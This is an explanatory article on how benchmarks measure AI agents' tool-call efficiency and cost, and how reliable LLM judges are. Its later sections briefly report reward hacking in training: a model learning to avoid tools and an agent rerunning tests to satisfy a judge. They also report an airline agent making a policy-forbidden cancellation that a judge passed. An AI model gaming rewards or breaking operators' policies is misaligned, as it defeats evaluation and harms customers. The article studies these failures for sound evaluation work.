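On the leaderboard's charts, higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a science benchmark, o4-mini matched GPT-5's accuracy of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. On a web-navigation benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Most results come from a single run, so chance could easily explain the two-point difference in accuracy,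 but not the ninefold difference in cost. The frontier is uncertain for the same reason. One of the coding benchmarks has only 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

An agent's position on a dollar chart also changes when its provider changes prices. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would cut its cost per solved task to a fifth without any change in its paths. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from 24 September 2025 and did not deduct the discounts that one coding agent received for text the provider had already processed, which makes that agent's reported costs too high.

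Charts that use tokens instead of dollars aren't affected by price changes, but they can put different models on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model, was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on and on the dollar frontier for only one. Providers also count tokens differently, so their counts aren't directly comparable. If a benchmark publishes its token counts and the date of its prices, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

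## How does an LLM judge score the efficiency of a path?

Some benchmark builders use an LLM judge to score efficiency because a count of tool calls doesn't show whether each call was justified. For example, whether an agent was right to read a spreadsheet back after writing to it depends on what the agent knew and what could have gone wrong. In some benchmarks, the judge gives the whole path one efficiency rating. In others, it labels every tool call as useful or not, and efficiency is the share of useful calls.

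### One rating for the whole path

In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues give their judge the vague version of the task that the agent saw, the detailed original, the agent's final answer, the number of rounds, a summary of the path and the list of available tools. The judge also receives notes that o4-mini made while writing the task, which describe which calls need the results of other calls and which could run in parallel. The agent never sees these notes, and the judge is not supposed to require the path to match them exactly.

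The judge returns six scores from 1 to 10, each with a written reason. Two concern completion, two concern the choice and use of tools, and two concern planning. The planning scores are "dependency awareness", which is about making calls in the order that their inputs require, and "parallelism and efficiency". The rubric ties both to percentages:

| Score | Parallelism and efficiency | Dependency awareness |
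|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Over 70% of calls redundant, or under 30% of parallelizable tasks run in parallel | 10–30% of dependency chains perfectly executed |
| 4–6 | 40–60% redundant, or 40–60% run in parallel | 40–60% |
| 7–8 | 20–30% redundant, and 70–80% run in parallel | 70–80% |
| 9–10 | Under 10% redundant, and 90–100% run in parallel | 90–100% |

The efficiency bands have gaps and overlaps. A path that runs every parallelizable task in parallel but makes 15% redundant calls fits none of them. A path with 50% redundant calls and almost nothing run in parallel fits both of the lowest two. The worked examples in the judge's instructions don't resolve this, because they count only missed parallelism. In them, a path that runs 8 of 10 parallelizable tasks in parallel scores 8, however many of its calls are redundant.

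The eight-call path from the exchange-rate example falls in the lowest band, even if the judge doesn't penalize any of the extra calls, because the agent ran none of its three independent lookups in parallel.

The instructions also push scores down. The judge should "default to 4–5" without strong evidence for a higher score, and should choose the lower score when in doubt. "Perfectly executed" requires the best available tool, ideal inputs, no redundant calls, as few rounds as possible and a concise answer. If one of these is missing, that portion of the work counts as 0% perfect. Because this definition applies to all six scores, a redundant call can also lower an agent's marks for completion, even when the user got everything they asked for.

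### What MCP-Bench's efficiency scores reflect

Wang and colleagues convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 (after averaging five ratings of each path, with the rubric in a different order each time). In the 2025 results, efficiency was the lowest of the six judged scores for all 20 models. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Calls per task | Rounds per task | Efficiency | Task fulfilment |
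|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 0.359 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.4 | 4.0 | 0.355 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | 9.2 | 0.339 | 0.677 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 5.8 | 0.272 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 155.6 | 17.3 | 0.141 | 0.261 |

The agents had clear instructions to avoid redundant calls and to run independent calls together, so they knew the criterion but still scored badly. The strict rubric probably accounts for some of the low scores.

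GPT-5 made 79 calls and Qwen3-235B made 16, yet they got nearly the same efficiency rating. This could be fair, since the rubric is about proportions and GPT-5 may not have wasted a larger share of its calls. But GPT-4o made about as few calls as Qwen and scored much lower. Across all 20 models, the published efficiency scores have a correlation of 0.93 with task fulfilment and only −0.66 with the number of calls.

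Completion and efficiency scores may be correlated because better agents waste less. The judge's overall assessment of the attempt may also influence every score. The definition of "perfectly executed" would produce some correlation too, since it counts efficiency in the completion score. Inserting a few useless calls into a successful path and checking which scores fall could help distinguish between these explanations.

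The rating also doesn't show what an agent did wrong. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 9.0 calls per round and GPT-5 averaged 8.6, so both ran many calls together, and Llama's low score probably comes from redundant calls. The judge's written reasons might confirm this. Code could count exact repeat calls and the calls per round before the judge starts, so the judge would only have to decide what code can't, such as whether a call was unnecessary or whether two tasks could have run in parallel.

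Efficiency has little direct influence on the ranking. The published overall scores match a plain average of four parts: completion, tool use, planning, and programmatic checks on whether calls were valid and ran without errors. Efficiency is half of the planning part, so it has a weight of one eighth. The best and worst efficiency scores differ by 0.218, which changes the overall score by only 0.027, while overall scores range from 0.428 to 0.749.

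### Efficiency next to planning, or inside ordering

*MCPEval* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser rating. Its judge scores a path from 0.0 to 1.0 on planning, execution flow, tool selection and usage, adaptability, efficiency and context awareness. Efficiency means a concise solution with no redundancy. The published criteria set no percentages and don't mention parallel calls.

Average efficiency was 0.789 in the analysis of individual tasks and 0.726 in a separate analysis by model and subject area. Both figures are at least twice the best score in MCP-Bench, although both benchmarks tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3. The tasks differ, and so do the judges' instructions. A judge told to "find flaws first" will give lower scores. An efficiency rating of 0.7 therefore can't be interpreted without its rubric, and ratings from different benchmarks can't be usefully compared.

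MCPEval shows why a judge's rating can be useful. It also has a program compare an agent's calls with a reference path recorded by GPT-4.1. On that check, o3 matched the reference's tool names only 59% of the time. The judge rated o3's paths at 0.88 on average and its completion at 0.95, so o3 was apparently doing good work with different tool calls. But the judge's path and completion ratings have a correlation of 0.79, which raises the same doubt as in MCP-Bench about how separate the ratings are.

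Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, use a judge to check test scenarios rather than the runs of live agents. A model generated the scenarios from tool descriptions, and the judge scores four aspects of the tool calls in each: whether any tool was needed, whether the tools were the right ones, whether their order made sense, and whether their inputs were correct. "Execution efficiency" is one of three parts of the score for order, so it makes up a twelfth of the total. A scenario with only one call gets no order score, so its efficiency isn't scored either. Only 181 of the 391 records the judge scored had an order score.

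The judge also looks for redundant or unnecessary calls, but Karumuri and colleagues record this overuse without counting it directly towards the score. They argue that whether a tool was needed matters more. The resulting score for tool need is perfect in 98% of records, because a scenario about using tools will almost always need one. Unnecessary calls are more common in practice, but they can lower the total only through the small efficiency component or the judge's assessment of the chosen tools. Giving overuse so little weight is reasonable for screening scenarios, where an extra call does little harm, but it would be a poor choice for comparing agents that cost money to run.

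In FinTrace, by contrast, code alone scores efficiency. Cao and colleagues use the judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the tool calls were and how far each turn advanced the task. These ratings help identify agents that score well on efficiency because they do little. OSS-120B gets a near-perfect 0.992 for the number of rounds but only 1.89 for progress, while Claude Opus 4.6 gets 0.926 for rounds and 3.49 for progress.

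### A label for each call

A judge can also go through the path one call at a time. *Eta Given Delta*, by Nyx Iskandar and Perla Gamez of the company Foam, gives this approach a formal basis. The marginal utility of call i is the change it makes to the chance of success:

Δ(i) = P(success | calls 1 to i) − P(success | calls 1 to i − 1)

A call is useful if Δ(i) is above zero. If the call changes nothing or makes success less likely, it isn't useful. The efficiency of a path is then

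tool efficiency = useful calls / all calls

To estimate the sign of Δ(i), Iskandar and Gamez show a judge, GPT-5.4, the path before the call, the call, an excerpt from the result, and the path after the result came back. The judge labels the call "positive" or "non_positive", gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and adds a short reason. It should answer "positive" only when the call "clearly increases" the likelihood of success, so doubtful calls tend to count as waste. Iskandar and Gamez don't show the judge anything that happened later in the path or tell it whether the agent succeeded.

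Calls commonly received a positive label because a log contained the exact error or a narrower search focused the investigation. They received the other label when they returned irrelevant material, the agent had written the query incorrectly, or a valid query found nothing.

### The removal experiment

If the labels are right, removing a tool whose calls are mostly useless shouldn't reduce the number of tasks an agent solves. Iskandar and Gamez tested this on 25 debugging tasks, in which an agent repairs faulty software and unit tests check whether the repair works. Besides basic tools for reading and editing code, the agent had up to three sources of information: system logs, the developers' chat and their ticket tracker. Two models attempted every task with all three sources, with only the logs, and with none of the three, which gave 150 paths.

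| | GPT-5.3-Codex, all three | GPT-5.3-Codex, logs only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all three | Gemini 3.1 Pro, logs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed (of 25) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Useful log calls | 52 of 79 | 58 of 87 | 26 of 47 | 23 of 43 |
| Useful chat calls | 7 of 49 | – | 3 of 23 | – |
| Useful ticket calls | 23 of 76 | – | 3 of 34 | – |
| Mean tool efficiency | 0.359 | 0.720 | 0.367 | 0.593 |

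Removing the chat and the tickets sharply raised mean efficiency for both models without reducing the number of tasks passed. Removing the logs as well cut the passes to 6 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results were expected from the labels, since logs were the only source with more useful calls than useless ones.

The rise in efficiency is less impressive than it looks, because it came from losing the calls with the worst labels. The agents didn't search the logs any better. The share of useful log calls barely changed, from 66% to 67% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 55% to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Iskandar and Gamez point out that the rise wasn't guaranteed, because an agent can change how many calls it makes when its tools change. The agents could have replaced the lost calls with pointless log searches. The experiment usefully shows that they didn't, but it is little evidence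 of whether the labels are accurate.

The pass counts are even weaker evidence. Without the logs, one model passed three fewer tasks and the other passed four fewer. Even if every task whose result changed went from pass to fail, a fair coin would produce splits that lopsided 25% and 12.5% of the time. Both models did worse without the logs, but they attempted the same 25 tasks, so their results aren't independent. With so few tasks, it is also hard to establish that the chat and tickets make no difference. If a tool turned a fail into a pass on one task in 20, there would still be a 28% chance that it did so on none of these 25.

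### Whole tools and single calls

The experiment removed whole tools, but the efficiency score depends on labels for individual calls. The judge labelled 30 of GPT-5.3-Codex's chat and ticket calls as useful, yet the model passed one more task without those tools. Some of the labels may have been wrong, or the calls may have helped but the agent could find the same information in the logs or code without them. The benefits may also have been too small to show up in 25 tasks. We can't tell from the results which explanation is right, so they don't validate individual labels.

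Iskandar and Gamez's method of judging a tool from its calls has a related problem. They treat a positive sum of marginal utilities as equivalent to more useful calls than useless ones, but the two can differ. Suppose one log search finds the fault and raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, and three other searches change nothing. The sum is +0.4, so the tool was valuable, but a count of one useful call and three useless ones would suggest removing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's logs come close to this case. They had only five more useful calls than useless ones, but removing them coincided with the loss of four passes.

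The figures also leave out most of what the agents did. They cover only calls to the logs, chat and tickets, all of which are read-only. Commands, file searches and edits to the code don't count, although the formula divides by all calls. Iskandar and Gamez didn't remove any tool that makes changes, because the agents probably couldn't have finished the tasks without it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about calls that change something, which matter most for an agent that books flights or updates customer records.

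### Measuring the difference instead of guessing it

A tester could replace the judge's guess with a measurement by restarting the agent many times from just before the call and from just after it. Iskandar and Gamez mention this method but prefer the judge because it is cheaper, and they argue that they need only the sign of the difference.

The sign of an effect is easy to find only when the effect is large. By a standard sample-size calculation, detecting a rise from 20% to 60% takes about 20 runs from each point, while detecting a rise from 36% to 46% takes about 375. Measuring every call this way would take far too many runs, but a tester could measure a small sample of calls with large expected effects and use the results to check the judge.

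The runs would also need a better definition of marginal utility. Suppose an agent needs the euro rate for a task, always looks it up, and then completes the task 90% of the time. If the agent is restarted from just before the lookup, it looks up the rate again and still succeeds 90% of the time. The formula therefore gives an essential call a marginal utility of zero. To measure what the lookup contributes, the tester has to block it in one set of runs. The judge presumably compares making the call with not making it anyway, since most readers would interpret "did this call help?" that way.

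### Hindsight

An LLM judge may label a search useless even if it was sensible when the agent made it. For example, an agent with good reason to suspect the payment service might search its logs for errors and find none. The judge can see the empty result and may well label the search useless, since *Eta Given Delta* lists empty results among the common reasons for that label. If each sensible search has a one-in-three chance of finding the fault, an agent that makes only sensible searches could have a tool efficiency of about 33%. Another agent could score higher just because its bugs were easier to find. Conversely, a wild guess that happens to find the fault counts as useful.

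An empty result can also be useful, because it can rule out the payment service and send the agent to the right place next. The judge isn't given the later calls, so whether it credits such a result depends on how far ahead it reasons. It may also dismiss a log entry as irrelevant when that entry turns out to be decisive ten calls later. MCP-Bench's judge is given the whole path and the final answer, so it can recognise a delayed benefit, but it is also more prone to hindsight bias.

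How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A developer deciding whether to keep a tool can reasonably judge its calls in hindsight, since a tool that almost never returns anything helpful is of little use, even if each query looked sensible. For comparing agents, it would be fairer to hide the result from the judge and ask whether the call was reasonable given what the agent knew. A second label could record whether the call helped. An agent would probably need better tools if many of its calls were reasonable but few helped, and better judgement if few were reasonable.

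The eight-call path's score depends on whether the read-back counts as useful. If the tool search counts as useful, the path's tool efficiency is 6/8 (0.75) with the read-back counted and 5/8 (0.625) without it. Under the instructions in *Eta Given Delta*, the read-back would probably not count as useful whenever the sheet turned out to be correct, because confirming a correct result doesn't make it more correct. If the write had silently saved nothing, the same decision to read the sheet back would have rescued the task and counted as useful.

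Neither figure would change if the agent made its three lookups together, although that would lift the path out of MCP-Bench's lowest band.

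## Do fewer tool calls mean a better agent?

Cutting tool calls improves an agent only if those calls weren't helping. The agents that make the fewest calls are among the best on some benchmarks and among the worst on others.

### What comparisons between models show

In LiveMCPBench's 2025 results, models that used their tools more usually solved more tasks. Mo and colleagues count tool executions separately from searches for tools. Six of their 12 models show the pattern and its exceptions:

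| Model (2025) | Tool executions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.24 | 52.63% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.93 | 70.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.59 | 78.95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.12 | 48.42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.11 | 48.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 41.05% |

Across all 12 models, executions and success have a correlation of 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 0.99 tools per task, although the tasks were meant to need more than one, so it was probably skipping necessary work. But the three heaviest users rank in reverse order of their calls, and DeepSeek-R1 made more than twice as many calls as Qwen3-235B for the same result. (Sonnet's lead over Opus is only eight tasks, so it could be chance.)

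The relationship reverses in *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on three-dimensional scenes. The rank correlation between the amount of interaction and the score is −0.68. The top model, Doubao, averaged 11.4 calls per run, while Claude Opus averaged 39.1 and GPT 5.4 averaged 19.9, with nearly identical scores.

In the April 2026 results of Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 came within 3 points of Claude Opus 4.6 at about a fifth of the cost ($6.27 against $31.61). Taking fewer turns accounts for only a small part of that saving. Going by the totals Li and colleagues publish, Opus took 1.4 times as many turns, used 1.9 times as many tokens per turn and cost 1.9 times as much per token. DeepSeek V3.2 took the most turns of all 13 models (617) and passed only 51.4% of the tasks, but was the cheapest at $0.56.

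In DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues similarly found that the most accurate models did not use the most tokens, and that models with similar prompt sizes differed by more than 20 points in accuracy.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort left accuracy equal or lower in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and raised it in the other 15. That is close to what we would expect if the extra effort made no difference on average. The abstract describes higher effort as reducing accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include cases where accuracy didn't change. Token use and accuracy were positively correlated on 6 of the 9 benchmarks.

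Anyone who uses call counts or costs from that leaderboard's archive also has to clean the data. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found the grader's own actions mixed in with the agent's in 68% of 2,334 stored records from the airline tasks. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the complete correct sequence was listed anyway. Token and dollar totals were exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and posted warnings, but as of early November they had not corrected the old numbers. Doubling could easily change which of two similar agents looks cheaper, though it can't explain a ninefold difference in cost.

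### Why these comparisons can't show cause

Models differ in much more than the number of tool calls they make. A stronger model may both explore more and interpret the results better. If so, requiring a weaker model to make more calls wouldn't make it as successful.

Comparing one agent's long and short paths has a different problem, because hard tasks need more calls. Suppose an agent makes 5 calls on each easy task and solves 90% of them, and makes 20 calls on each hard task and solves 30%. Its long paths fail much more often, but it would probably solve even fewer hard tasks if it stopped after 5 calls.

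*TurnCost* (2026) attributes 84% of the variation in the logarithm of coding agents' cost per run to the number of turns. It calls it an open question whether agents could take fewer turns without losing success. Answering that requires an experiment that uses the same agent and tasks throughout and changes only how long the agent may work.

### Experiments that limit calls

Several experiments from 2026 vary the limit on tool calls, and success tends to rise steeply with the limit and then level off. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gave an agent between 10 and 50 calls to answer each question from a database of linked facts. On the larger set of 258 questions, accuracy was 63.6% with 10 calls, and the agent ran out of calls on 118 questions. Accuracy rose until the limit reached 30, where the agent ran out on only 11 questions, and then levelled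 off. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks, success rose when the limit went from 5 calls to 10 and hardly changed at 15.

So very tight limits do cause failures. The plateau shows only that the agent rarely chose to make further calls, not that those calls would have been useless. In the database experiment, the agent stopped on its own after an average of about 13 turns on the larger set.

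An agent may also behave differently if it is told how many tool calls it has left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard web-research questions. It answered 10.3% correctly with a limit of 10 calls per tool, and 12.6% with a limit of 100. When the software showed the remaining budget after each call, the agent reached 12.8% with a limit of 10. It made 8.5 searches per question, compared with 14.2 under the limit of 100. The differences in accuracy are small relative to the noise, but the results suggest that better-planned calls can substitute for more calls.

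The limit on turns can change which agent scores higher. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained models had a clear lead when they could take many turns, but it shrank under tight limits and reversed on some tasks. One likely reason is that training mostly improved recovery from mistakes, which takes extra turns. From identical starting points in a coding benchmark, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% just after an error.

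A limit can also accidentally bias a comparison. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) first stopped coding agents after 60 turns, which cut off runs with brief task descriptions more often than runs with detailed ones. When the researchers reran the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded. The original limit would have made brief descriptions look much worse than they were.

### Stopping on evidence

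A fixed limit treats finished and unfinished tasks alike. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested rules that stop a coding agent once it has evidence of success. They replayed about 6,000 recorded runs, saved the code at intermediate points and scored it with hidden tests. A rule that only ends a run can't affect what the agent did earlier, so the recording shows what the agent would have submitted if the rule had stopped it there. Comparing each run with a shortened version of itself also removes most of the random variation between runs. For one agent, detecting a 2-point change in the solve rate takes 56 tasks this way and about 1,200 with separate runs.

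In runs where its own tests passed, the model Qwen3.6-27B, using the harness mini-SWE-agent, ran 18 more commands after the first pass, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of them, it submitted the same code it had when the tests first passed. In a replication on 386 runs, ending the run once the tests had passed twice on the same code cut costs by 23%. The solve rate fell by 1 percentage point, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a drop of more than 2 points.

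What early stopping costs in quality depends on three quantities:

change in solve rate = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would later have changed its code, and δ is the average net benefit of those changes, counting repairs as +1 and breakages as −1. In a second harness, SWE-agent, the same model would have changed its code after 40% of the stops, against 10% in mini-SWE-agent. The changes were about equally useful (δ was 0.08 in SWE-agent and 0.07 in mini-SWE-agent), so stopping early lowered the solve rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18, meaning that its later changes broke more than they repaired, and stopping it early raised its solve rate by 0.9 points.

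Extra work thus helped one agent and harmed another at the same point in the same kind of task. Predicting this would have required looking at what the agents did with their calls, rather than just how many they made.

### Combining completion and efficiency

A benchmark that wants one overall score has to decide how much efficiency should count. Suppose one agent fails a task but gets 0.6 for partial completion and 1.0 for efficiency, while another completes the task in 10 calls where a reference path needs 3, and gets 1.0 and 0.3. Some common ways of combining the scores rank the failure first:

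| Rule | Failed run | Successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Completion × efficiency | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average, but any failure scores 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Success within 12 calls | Fail | Pass |
| Success within 6 calls | Fail | Fail |

Giving completion more weight doesn't fully solve the problem. In this example, the successful run scores higher once completion has more than 64% of the weight. But if the failed run gets 0.9 for partial completion and 1 for efficiency, while the successful run gets 0 for efficiency, completion needs more than 91%. The more partial credit a failed run can earn, the less weight efficiency can have if successful runs are to score higher.

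Setting every failure's score to zero solves the problem, because a success then always scores higher than a failure and efficiency only affects the ranking among successes. The drawback is that a near miss gets the same score as an attempt that achieved nothing, so the benchmark should publish partial completion separately.

Another option is to report efficiency separately from the score. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of investigations into natural disasters, reports interaction, computation, time and tokens for each system but leaves them out of its score. Readers can then decide how much a saved call matters to them. This suits a research benchmark, though someone choosing between 25 systems still has to weigh efficiency against the score.

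A budget makes efficiency part of the definition of success, so no weights are needed. Any single limit is arbitrary, but a benchmark can fix this by reporting success at several. *The Default Trap* (2026) does this at 10, 20, 40 and 60 responses, using the same recorded runs. For Gemini on airline tasks, one set of plans doubled success within ten responses, from 7.7% to 15.4%. Within twenty responses, the agent without a plan did slightly better, with 30.8% against 28.2%. These gaps probably amount to a few tasks, but they show that a benchmark with one limit could have found that the plans helped or that they didn't, depending on the limit. Reporting success at several budgets seems most useful for most readers, because an airline with impatient customers and a laboratory running jobs overnight can each look up the limit that matters to them.

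### The trouble with counting only successes

Averaging the calls in successful runs seems a natural way to keep quick failures from looking efficient. But a weak agent succeeds mostly on easy tasks, which have short paths. Suppose a benchmark has five easy and five hard tasks:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | Solves all 5, with 4 calls each | Solves all 5, with 3 calls each |
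| Hard tasks | Solves none, after 20 calls each | Solves all 5, with 12 calls each |
| Calls per successful run | 4 | 7.5 |
| Calls per run on tasks both solved | 4 | 3 |
| All calls divided by tasks solved | 24 | 7.5 |

The weak agent looks almost twice as efficient when measured by calls per successful run, even though the strong agent needed fewer calls on every task. Comparing only the tasks that both agents solved removes the error.

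This fix works best for comparing two agents at a time. In DynamicMCPBench, only 2% of the 750 tasks were solved by all 24 models, so a comparison of all the models would rest on about 15 tasks, nearly all of them easy. Comparing pairs keeps more tasks, but each pair then has its own set, so the results may not produce one consistent ranking.

Comparing only tasks that both agents solved also leaves out the calls made in failed runs. The weak agent made 100 calls on hard tasks without solving any, and the user pays for those calls too. *The Default Trap* therefore counts every attempted call, including errors and repeats, in both failed and successful runs. The count on tasks both agents solved measures how directly an agent works when it can do the job, while the count across all runs measures what a user spends per finished task.

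### Calls that only look wasted

An efficiency score is most likely to discourage calls that check for errors, such as the read-back in the exchange-rate example. A check is worth making if p × L > c, where p is the chance that it catches an error, L is the loss it prevents and c is its cost. If a check costs 1 cent and catches one error in 1,000 uses, it is worth making when the error would cost more than $10. Reading back a flight booking after making it would easily pass that test, and so would confirming a caller's identity before changing an account.

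The coding experiments give some direct evidence of the value of a second check. Having the rule stop Qwen3.6-27B after the first passing test in mini-SWE-agent saved 24% to 31% of the cost but lost up to 3.9 points. Waiting for a second pass on the same code saved somewhat less and lost 1.0 to 1.7 points on new runs and tasks. The agent's own tests were weak evidence that the code was correct, since it failed the hidden tests in about 30% of the runs that the rule stopped.

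Recovering from mistakes takes extra calls too, since an agent almost always has to make another call after one fails. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that corrected a failed call or a missed instruction partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, though this is a correlation.

Questions to the user are harder to score, because they take the user's time as well as the agent's. A good question can prevent a wrong purchase, but asking one can make the agent fail a DynamicMCPBench task, and τ-bench doesn't check whether the agent got the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. With a grader like that, an efficiency score would reward the agent for skipping the confirmation and breaking the policy. Benchmark builders can avoid this by making required confirmations a condition of success and leaving them out of the call count.

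Some repeated calls are waste, and completion scores don't always show it. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) examined agents whose software shortened their record of earlier steps to save tokens, which meant they had to fetch forgotten data again. With the full record, all 10 runs in one condition stayed within twice the reference number of calls. When the software kept only a fifth or a tenth of the record, none did. Poor memory caused these extra calls, so penalising them makes sense.

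### Efficiency as a training target

Efficiency scores do more damage when developers use them to train models. *S1-VL* (2026), which presents a model for scientific questions about images, used reinforcement learning with a reward for making few tool calls. An attempt with no calls earned a perfect efficiency score, and the model learned never to use a tool. The developers then changed the reward to give no efficiency credit for zero calls, full credit for one and less for more than one, and added a bonus for using a tool at all. This stopped the model from abandoning tools, but the new reward still favours exactly one call, even when a question needs none or three.

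Not penalising calls causes the opposite failure. In a chemistry experiment, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a model for making all the required calls and didn't penalise extra ones. The model made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and 97% of its attempts reached the call limit without giving an answer. Rewards that also penalised unnecessary calls brought the average to within 0.1 of the number needed.

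Allowing a few extra calls is a sensible compromise. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) applies no penalty up to a budget of B calls, and beyond it subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to (n − B)/B for n calls. In the paper's example, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, which leaves room to check a write or retry a failed call. Removing the penalty lowered results by about 9 points across three benchmarks, so in this case discouraging excess calls made the agent more successful as well as more efficient.

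Developers can also have an LLM judge decide whether each call was needed. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), models had learned to call tools in response to superficial cues in the prompt, and a reward based on such a judge removed this behaviour without hurting performance. However, the experiments used synthetic data, and the judge is something new for the model to exploit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent rewarded for repeated attempts at a fix can rerun the same test command until it satisfies the judge. Its remedy is code that penalises empty repetition but never awards points, so an agent can't earn any by gaming it.

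The rule that failures score zero has a counterpart in training. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for planning which calls to run in parallel, but multiplies that reward by the score of the final answer, so a good plan that leads to a wrong answer earns no reward for planning.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to stop by itself, using examples from its own runs that ended after the second passing test. Over six training runs, the model's costs fell by an average of 30%. Its solve rate fell by an average of 1.2 points, with changes ranging from −3.1 to +1.2. When the researchers put the stopping points at random earlier commands, the model learned to stop too early and solved only 2.2% of its tasks. When they copied the timing from other runs, so that the stops no longer followed a passing test, the solve rate fell by 14.6 points.

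## How often do LLM judges get tool-call paths right?

Published estimates of how well LLM judges agree with people about agents' work range from barely better than chance to almost perfect. The lowest figures come from judges that had only a transcript, and the highest from judges that were given the correct outcome. Most of this evidence is about whether agents completed their tasks, and much less is known about whether judges can recognise wasted calls.

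### Consistent but wrong

In one case from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a comparison of graders on τ²-bench, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels it, the conversation ends politely, and an LLM judge passes the attempt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 airline and retail tasks three times each, with and without various safety checks, for a total of 2,160 conversations. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, then judged each conversation twice from the transcript, without seeing the policy or the expected result. A program separately compared the final database with the correct one.

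The judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of the conversations but agreed with the database check on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that the database check failed and failed 17 of the 1,153 that the check passed.

Even these percentages make the judge look better than it is, because it passed about 96% of everything it graded. Corrected for chance, its agreement with itself has a kappa of about 0.82, but its agreement with the database check has a kappa of only about 0.07. High agreement between repeated runs therefore doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are right.

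The database check can also be wrong, so two people labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the conversations, without seeing any grader's verdict. Im weighted this sample to represent all 2,160. The database check matched the people's labels 81.8% of the time, and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. A judge that passed every attempt would have matched them 56.8% of the time. By these figures, the judge passed about 92% of the attempts that the people labelled as failures.

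The two people were Im and a colleague, so their labels are less independent than they could be. They agreed fairly well on task correctness, with a kappa of 0.69, but poorly on whether the agent had followed the policy, with a kappa of 0.31 even after they had met to align their criteria. No grader did better on policy than a rule that labels every conversation compliant. A judge's low score on that question is hard to interpret if two people using the same document can't agree on the answer.

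### Forbidden changes to records

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed a record it should have left alone, as with the cancelled reservation. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy. The original set-up had cut long transcripts short, but with the full text the judge still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

A simple rule caught every forbidden change. It fails an attempt if a record changed in a task that calls for no change, or if nothing changed in a task that calls for one. This perfect result follows from the definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. Human reviewers identified 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing records, and the rule caught only 24 of them. In most of the cases it missed, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong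 time. Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change, which the judge wasn't told.

Stronger judges made different mistakes. Im gave several models the full transcripts of the 120 conversations:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct attempts failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
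| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Database check | 0 | 9 | 82% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly a better judge without the policy. With it, the model rejected almost everything, including 40 of the 55 attempts that the people considered fully correct. The policy made the model stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. A test that counted only forbidden changes would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy as the best judge in the study.

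### Judging plans on a large scale

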